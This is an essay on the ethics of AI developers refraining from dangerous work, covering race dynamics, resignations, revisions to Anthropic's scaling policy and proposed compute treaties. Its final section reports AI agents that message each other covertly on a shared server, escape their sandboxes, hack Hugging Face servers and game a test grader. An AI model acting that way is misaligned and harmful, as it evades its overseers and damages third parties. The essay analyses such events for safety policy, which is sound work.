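The principle doesn't help when someone else would take exactly the beans you leave. In such cases, Glover looks at side effects. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can look for more useful research, while the candidate who takes it instead may not care whether his work is useful. A refusal on principle can also make weapons research slightly less respectable among scientists. Someone who accepts the job and secretly works as slowly as he can has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some effects also reinforce themselves. When people stop buying a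 currency, for example, confidence in it falls and even fewer people buy it.

Glover admits that side effects don't always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do no good by refusing the work. But if a leading AI company stopped work because its next system was too dangerous, investors, politicians and its rivals' employees would hear about it within hours. The claim that refusing changes nothing is therefore least believable when a leading company makes it.

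### When a duty allows the lesser evil

Most deontologists would reject this excuse even if someone else really would build the system. Suppose two men each intend to kill a woman, and each will do it if the other doesn't. Either man can say that she would die anyway. If this excused one, it would excuse the other, and she could be murdered without anyone having done wrong. Each man has a duty to her not to kill her, and the other man's intentions do not cancel it.

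AI companies are in a similar position when they cite each other's plans to excuse their own. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI, and American companies now worry about China.

The claim that refusing would make things worse is harder to dismiss because it appeals to the interests of the people at risk. Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. As Glover notes, Williams doesn't say that Jim must refuse, only that it isn't obvious he should accept. Many deontologists would say he has a lesser-evil justification for accepting, because the prisoner he shoots would have died anyway and nineteen others live. MacIntosh (2022) allows something similar in the weapons industry, arguing in *The Sniper and the Psychopath* that most of the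 industry's moral rules bind absolutely but some can give way in particular situations.

A developer that wants to use this justification should be able to show four things:

1. If it doesn't build the system, someone else will very probably build a comparably dangerous one at about the same time.
2. Its participation lowers the total risk, even after counting how much it speeds up its rivals.
3. It could not lower the risk as much in a less dangerous way, for example by staying slightly behind the frontier and paying for safety research.
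4. It is not itself a major reason why the others are racing.

Jim meets all four conditions. The captain had decided to shoot the prisoners before Jim arrived and can't claim that he is shooting them because of Jim. A leading AI company may meet the first condition but will find the others difficult, especially the fourth.

If a developer meets all of these conditions, the world's eight billion people are safer with the developer than without it, and each of them has a reason to want it to continue. Even then, the justification covers only actions that lower the risk. It might cover training a model in order to study its dangers, but not releasing that model a month early to win customers.

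### One chance in six

Suppose the chance that AI causes human extinction is 10% if a careful company leads and 12% if that company withdraws and a less careful rival leads. Staying would save 160 million lives in expectation, so it seems that the careful company should stay.

But its withdrawal might help bring about a general halt, for example by alarming voters or encouraging employees elsewhere to object. Let q be the probability that it does. If a halt would remove the risk entirely, and none would happen if the company stayed, the risk after withdrawal is 12% × (1 − q). When q is one in six, the risk is 12% × 5/6, or 10%, the same as if the company had stayed. At any higher value of q, withdrawing is safer.

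In general, if the risk is a with the careful company in the lead and b without it, withdrawing lowers the total risk when

q > 1 − a/b

| Risk with the careful company leading | Risk if it withdraws and nobody halts | Chance of a halt needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% |
| 10% | 15% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 9% | 13% | 31% |
| 11% | 11% | anything above zero |

The last two rows change each of the original estimates by one percentage point, which moves the answer from almost nothing to nearly one in three. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a point. If a halt still left a 5% risk, perhaps because some work continued in secret, the company would need to raise the chance of a halt by 29 points instead of 17. If there was already a 30% chance of a halt with the company still in the race, an increase of about 12 points would be enough.

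One in six is a lot to expect from one company's withdrawal. If a withdrawal raised the chance of a halt by only three points, it would lower the total risk only if the rival-led risk was below about 10.3%. So the example shows that being more careful than one's rivals isn't enough to justify staying, but not that careful companies should generally withdraw. The risk might also fall without a halt. If the remaining companies slowed down because they had one fewer competitor, b could be lower than a, and the careful company would raise the risk by staying.

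The calculation is simplest for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. The risk is then the same whether a careful developer or a rival builds it first, so the careful developer achieves nothing by leading. Even a small chance that withdrawing would contribute to a halt is reason enough to withdraw.

### Who makes the guesses

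The people who estimate these numbers usually work for the company that wants to continue, and their shares and their work are worth more if it does. They can easily overestimate how reckless the rivals are and underestimate the chance of a halt.

The industry's history gives a reason to be suspicious of this reply. Häggström writes that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. The founders of each new company apparently thought they would do better than the existing ones. At most one of the four companies can be the most careful, but each new one gave the others another competitor.

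Rendall and colleagues also raise the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take the same dangerous step, the least cautious group decides whether it happens. Suppose five companies examine an unsafe design, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe and building it. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A company that alone thinks a system is safe enough should therefore suspect that it is mistaken.

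Some of the guesses concern foreign rivals. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public conduct. They point out that much of the lobbying that cites this supposed race comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in fewer rules. But they also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. So even if American companies are wrong about China, someone else could still eventually try to build it.

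### A race that can change its rules

Many people describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals each decide whether to race or hold back. Each would most like to race alone, then for both to hold back, then for both to race, and last to hold back alone. Whatever the other does, each does better by racing. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Häggström compares the AI companies to players who always make the selfish choice in this game.

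The dilemma depends on how the rivals rank the outcomes. A country that races alone to superintelligence and loses control of it is destroyed along with everyone else, so it may not rank racing alone first. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when two purely self-interested states would pause.

In their model, winning safely is worth 1 to a state. If the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. A catastrophe costs both states C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. Two evenly matched states that both pause each have a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 0.5. If one of them races while the other pauses, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, its chance of winning rises to about 82%. Its expected payoff is then

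0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. So a state will keep to a joint pause if it thinks the step from defeat to catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as the step from victory to defeat. The ratio must be much higher for a state to pause while its rival races. The table gives the formulas' results for evenly matched states.

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
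|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Winner gains less, little uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, states with a C below 1.6 face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a problem of trust, because each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Officials who believe the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" have a C close to zero, because they consider defeat about as bad as extinction. But most people probably consider extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as a foreign power's dominance.

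In the model, a state that is ahead becomes more willing to pause because it will probably win anyway. The state behind becomes more tempted to race, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The leader can therefore rationally pause while its rival carries on.

The model refutes the common assertion that racing is always in a state's own interest, but it can't show that a moratorium would work. Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes all the danger and that one of the pausing states still reaches superintelligence safely. Their 15% is a judgement based on surveys that asked somewhat different questions. They also leave out third countries, domestic politics and the possibility that the loser builds a dangerous system later. Their evidence that states are taking the risk more seriously includes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked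 in January 2025.

Some people who worry about safety still recommend racing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States needed a healthy lead so that it could spend part of it on making superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not start a war to stop the United States or refuse the safety rules that Washington later imposed. He also assumed that the American government would want to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign of that. A company that wants a lead so that it can slow down later should say how large a lead it needs and what it will do once it has one, because otherwise it can always say that it needs to be slightly further ahead.

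### Stop if the others stop

If rival companies don't trust one another to stop, each may have a conditional duty to stop if the others do. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI*, one commenter notes that a single laboratory has little power to pause AI globally unless it coordinates with the others. He adds that many people end the argument there because they consider coordination infeasible.

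OpenAI's charter makes a promise of this kind. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise is admirable, but it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a competitor's values and precautions are good enough.

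Two companies can each sincerely promise to stop if the other does, then race until one of them causes a catastrophe, without either breaking its promise. A conditional duty is therefore worth little without a second duty to make the condition more likely. A company should say which work it would stop, which rivals would have to stop too, and what evidence would convince it that they had. It should support laws that would bind it along with its competitors, and it should not cite a race with China to defeat them. It should also respond to serious offers from rivals. A company gives up far less by taking these steps than by leaving the industry, so if it won't take them, it can't plausibly claim that only its rivals prevent it from stopping.

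The duty sometimes holds even if other developers won't stop. Suppose a company is about to train a system that no rival could match for two years. The company can't use its rivals as an excuse for exposing people to the danger now. The rivals might catch up later, but by then researchers will have had two more years to work on safety and governments two more years to agree on rules. And if a company's participation doesn't lower the total risk, it must stop whether or not the others do.

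### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The reply that someone else will build it is strongest for individual employees. A large AI company can replace most engineers within weeks, and few could stop a project alone. If an engineer makes a two-year project 1% faster than her replacement would have, it finishes about a week earlier.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem during the Second World War. He had been working in Britain, and he joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He no longer had a reason to take part, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

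People often describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay he recalled why others stayed. Some were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide about its use.

His departure did not noticeably delay the bomb. It also had few of the side effects Glover describes, because Rotblat agreed to tell his colleagues he was leaving for personal reasons. His influence came later, through the Pugwash Conferences, which he helped to found in 1957 and which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

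Rotblat had joined because of a rival, and he treated that reason as one that could expire. An AI researcher who joins a company because of China or a less careful competitor should likewise know what evidence would show that the reason no longer applies.

### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon's resignation differed from Rotblat's mainly in how public it was. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Somebody else can do that work, but a warning from a person who has worked at both companies is much harder to replace.

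He also gave up money. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested at six. It is therefore unlikely that he was exaggerating AI's power in order to raise the company's value. He acknowledged one limit to his testimony, which was that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what it would do as the pressure increased. He also warned that people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

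Coxon urged researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and suggested agreements between rival laboratories on the pace of development or a temporary ban on some improvements. He did not tell all his former colleagues to resign. Others have left more quietly or for broader reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from a series of crises, of which AI was only one.

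Employees have more power together than alone. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The employees showed that a company can't replace nearly everyone at once, though they weren't trying to slow AI down. Employees who think a project is too dangerous can use the same method. For example, they can sign a pledge to stop work on it only once a certain number of colleagues have signed, so that no one has to give up a job in a protest too small to have any effect.

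### The case for staying

By contrast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in a November 2025 essay why he was leaving the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help shape Claude's character at Anthropic. He gave a double-digit probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic were building would destroy humanity's future, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in this. He also thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. But he believed he could do more good inside the company than outside it.

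This can be a sound reason, depending on the job. Someone who is unusually good at making models honest may reduce the danger compared with the person who would otherwise do the work. Coxon could not easily have said the same about pretraining, because a better pretraining researcher mainly makes models more capable. George's colleague gave him a third kind of reason, that he would do harmful work less well than his rival. Few AI companies would knowingly keep an employee who took the job for that reason, so the employee would have to hide his intentions, with the effects on character that Glover describes.

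Even good safety work has side effects that help the company. It makes models easier to sell and reassures regulators. A respected philosopher on the staff may also persuade other thoughtful people to join, so Carlsmith's reputation could help Anthropic whatever he achieves with Claude. An employee who counts the good influence of her work should count these effects too.

She should also expect her judgement to change. After a few years, most of her friends may work at the company, and her shares may be worth more than everything else she owns. She will then find it much harder to decide that a project has become too dangerous. If she stays to make the company safer, she can write down at the start what would make her leave, such as the company ignoring her team's findings when it releases a system. She can give the list to someone outside the company who will ask her about it.

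## Choose what to refrain from, and make it hold

A developer that accepts all five premises for a system it has planned still has to decide exactly what to give up. The danger remains if it gives up too little, but giving up more than it needs to deprives people of benefits and makes the decision harder to keep.

What a developer should refrain from depends on when the danger begins. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, distinguished deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which arise when a company merely possesses one. For example, a thief could copy the model, or it could escape while employees are using it.

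### Five ways to hold back

The strictest option is never to start a line of research. A company that has never tried to build a self-improving AI system has no such system that could be stolen or escape. But it can't stop other people from doing the research. It may also struggle to say where the forbidden work begins, since a model that writes better software can also write better AI software.

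In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre would rule out training neural networks that are better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. He thinks weaker systems can provide nearly all the benefits people really want, and he says humanity has already chosen not to pursue human cloning, germ-line engineering and advanced biological weapons. The record is mixed. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them.

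A company can instead train its models up to a stated capability and stop there. This avoids the dangers that appear only above that level, provided that tests detect the capability before training goes past it. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. It designed the tests to trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level it was worried about. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, so it would still be below that level. But this works only if someone knows where the danger starts. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large it should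 be.

If training exceeded the limit, the 2023 policy required the company to lock down the model's weights immediately and consider deleting them. Once a model exists, deleting every copy is the only sure way to prevent its theft.

Training a model without releasing it keeps it away from malicious customers, but thieves could still steal it, and the model could still cause harm on its own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke out of a locked test environment in July 2026 hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Not selling the model would not have protected either company. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build its successor sooner.

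Releasing a model to a few users preserves some of its benefits. Under its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic might give a small group of vetted researchers access to biological abilities that could help cancer research. The risk grows with the size of the group. If each organisation with access has an independent 1% chance per year of letting the model reach someone who would misuse it, the chance of at least one such failure is about 10% a year with ten organisations and 87% with 200. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off a user it catches misusing it.

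The mildest option is delay, which reduces only the dangers that somebody works on in the meantime. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a three-month delay could give other companies time to fix the flaws in their own, but only if they know what to look for. The same delay is unlikely to help much with a model whose goals nobody knows how to check.

A developer should choose the mildest option that removes the danger it faces. For a model that could help criminals but can't act on its own, strong security and limiting access to a few vetted users may be enough. If the danger is that the model itself could escape human control, the developer has to stop training before the model gains that ability. It then has to stick to its decision, which biologists have some experience of doing.

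### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might get out, and Berg put the experiment aside. Two years later, researchers had a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms, and many laboratories wanted to use it.

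In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider writing guidelines, and called for an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, scientists deferred the experiments.

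About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the hazard, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but they ruled out a few, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded in June 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

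Most of the people at Asilomar were scientists with an interest in the research, and they left biological weapons off the agenda. But in at least one place the public had a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and had a board of local residents, none of them molecular biologists, examine them. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards.

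### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

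One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. This made the warning more credible, since she was asking others to make a sacrifice she had already made.

Researchers discussed the warning at several conferences in 2025, including one at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. The main disagreement is about where to stop. A mirror ribosome, for example, would let chemists make mirror proteins, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The researchers who gave the warning in 2024 thought a complete mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to stop when they were close to making one.

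### How AI differs

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A limited number of laboratories, mostly at universities | Nobody yet | About a dozen companies with published safety policies, and some without |
| Money at stake | Little at first | Little, since mirror molecules are useful without mirror cells | The main business of several very valuable companies |
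| Detecting a breach | Hard, unless the researchers publish | Hard in a small laboratory, though the work would take years | Easier for large training runs, hard for research on better methods |
| Test for resuming | Containment that matches the hazard | Compelling evidence of safety | None agreed |

Whether restraint holds depends more on who funds the actors than on how many there are. In the 1970s, the NIH could withhold grants from American biologists who broke its guidelines. But AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want the next model sooner.

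Recombinant DNA research also shows how the prospect of profit can make restraint harder. A rule that had been easy to follow in 1974 was under strain by early 1977, when university and company laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Nobody was hurt, and the team later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved piece.

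Detecting violations may be the only part of enforcement that is easier in AI than in biology. A biologist can break a rule in an ordinary laboratory, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A stolen model or a new idea for training one more cheaply is much harder to find than a large training run.

AI's biggest disadvantage is that nobody has agreed on a test for resuming halted work. Biologists could release a harmless amount of weakened bacteria into a tank of sewage and count the survivors. AI developers have no comparable way to find out whether a system would stay under control, especially if it can recognise when it is being tested. Without an agreed test for resuming, a halt may go on long after the danger has passed, or end because people have lost patience.

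### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the policy was the first of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

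In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. In a report, the research organisation RAND had called its own strictest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible".

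Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts most weight on a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a conflict between its promise and safety that it had not yet faced.

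Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. This is a real problem, but it is a better argument for having someone else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold than for removing the pause.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. It also promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make that case, it will wait until it can too.

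Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

### Whether the promise still bound Anthropic

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke a promise, though it was right to admit that it wouldn't keep it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger had told an earlier critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that the company wouldn't move them.

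Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. That weakens the promise but doesn't cancel it, because the company gained by making it. Some people took jobs at Anthropic or supported it partly because they believed it would stop if it had to. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps its most notable feature.

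The lack of similar promises from rivals therefore can't have released Anthropic from its own. None of them had made one in 2023 either, and Anthropic knew this when it made its promise, partly in the hope that they would follow. It also wrote in the policy that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

The fact that some of the safeguards turned out to be impossible doesn't excuse Anthropic either. Nobody has to do the impossible, but a company can always pause, and Anthropic had promised to do so if it couldn't provide the safeguards.

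Anthropic's best defence is that keeping its promise would harm the people it was meant to protect. Suppose a factory owner promises the town downstream that he will shut his factory if its filters fail. The filters fail, but if he shuts, his customers will switch to a dirtier factory on the same river. The townspeople might well prefer him to stay open. But he should ask them, because only they can release him from his promise and he profits from staying open. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its policy with the approval of its own board. Its claim that the world would be less safe if it paused also depends on the same uncertain estimates of rivals' behaviour that make the reply about rivals hard to test.

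Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They compare three choices: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and then using the exception, or dropping it openly. They prefer the third because it is honest. A fourth choice would have been to keep the promise and let an independent body decide when the exception applied. That would have addressed the worry about falling behind rivals without leaving the decision to the company that profits from it.

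One commentator whom thezvi quotes noticed that critics of the change tend to talk about broken promises and duties, while its defenders talk about the greater good. But consequentialists have reason to care about broken promises too. If companies drop their commitments when they become hard to keep, rivals and governments will be less willing to rely on the next agreement, which will worsen the collective action problem that Anthropic describes.

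A developer has a duty not to build a system that would expose everyone to too great a risk, even if the developer never promised to hold back.

### Pacing the frontier together

If the problem is collective, the companies need to solve it together. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 within a week (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

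The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which supports the request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, similarly describes the tools as something to have ready if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories therefore gave up much less than Berg and Adamala did, but their signatures make it harder for their employers to say that nobody in the industry wants a slowdown.

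Sam Altman made a similar point on a podcast after the July hacking, which led OpenAI to pause some of its training. He said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden its defenses.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

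Outside evaluators can do a lot of good if they choose what to examine and can publish what they find, but if the company chooses them and can keep their findings secret, they mainly make it look more trustworthy. Coordinating the pace of AI development is harder. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so the companies would probably want the government's permission first. They would also have to decide what "pace" means, since a limit on releases would leave them free to race internally.

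Two proposals to governments are more specific. Aguirre wants national and international limits on how much computation anyone may use to train a neural network and how fast a trained network may run. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic steps of arithmetic, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

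| Proposal | What it would forbid | How others would check |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | With tools that governments would help to develop |
| Amodei's essay | Going faster than an agreed pace, once there is one | Outside evaluators working inside companies |
| Aguirre | Training or running networks above fixed limits on computation | Security features in the hardware |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers |

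The treaty would ban training any new model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, though people could keep using existing models. According to an estimate that Aguirre cites, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the treaty's limit.

The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Someone who secretly misused a permitted set of 16, running at half that speed, would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten hidden sets, if they could work together efficiently, would reach the ban in only about five months, so the treaty would have inspectors track new chips from the factory.

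Better training methods are a bigger threat to the limit, because they let developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The treaty would therefore restrict research too. But research is harder to inspect than chips, since a mathematician can think of a better method at home. Interviews and whistleblowers may catch large secret projects but will probably miss small ones. The restrictions would also stop a lot of harmless research.

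The draft acknowledges other downsides, including the loss of beneficial AI, the end of the American lead and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. It also concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, it would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up. Those estimates support Anthropic's view that restraint by one company gains little time. They also suggest that two governments could gain several times more, so a company that holds this view should be pressing for an agreement. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fall short of what its own argument requires.

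### Signs that restraint is failing

Companies usually abandon restraint by redefining a limit as they approach it, rather than announcing that they have dropped it. This can be hard to tell from honest correction, as Anthropic's record shows. In May 2025 the company decided that its security standard for more dangerous models need not cover sophisticated insiders, and it first applied the standard that same month. It said that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks in question. That may be true, but the explanation would have been more convincing a year earlier.

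Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research has changed more often. Until February 2026, a model crossed one threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In version 3.0, the test became whether a model could compress two years of progress into one, and Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. Since July, AI that greatly speeds up research doesn't cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays the same. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its former rate without AI, and AI restores it to that rate, AI accounts for half of all progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. But its promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, which it defines by this threshold, so a narrower definition also means the promises take effect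 later.

Some revisions make a policy stricter. Anthropic added the threshold for AI research in a 2024 revision, and in April 2026 it gave the trust that oversees the company the power to request outside reviews. To judge a revision, an outsider can check whether the company made it before or after seeing the relevant test results, and whether the company's revisions nearly always make it easier to continue development.

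Growing exceptions are another sign. In 2023 Anthropic's exception covered something like a reckless rogue state. In 2024 the company extended it to any leading developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Since 2026 Anthropic has been free to cross a threshold first, unless one of its two promises to delay applies. Each change had an explanation, but together they made what was once a rare exception the normal case.

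The clearest warning sign is that nobody outside the company can stop it from moving a limit or find out in time. Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and a yearly third-party review covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether its models were safe. It can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect, so employees and the public may not learn that a limit has moved until it is too late to object.

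## A full example: OpenAI's decisions on its Astra models in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. Over the next three months OpenAI paused training twice, released the model GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published a lot about these decisions, so an outsider can apply the five premises to them in order. But most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a stake in how people judged it.

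### The break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to May. OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Most were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they could install software through a shared server. In May they began leaving each other messages on that server and reaching the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month.

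On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had built a new one and were back on the internet.

They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents started looking for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found 14 exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the following days, agents used these and some previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Most of these agents already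 had the right answer to their task, but they carried on because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this.

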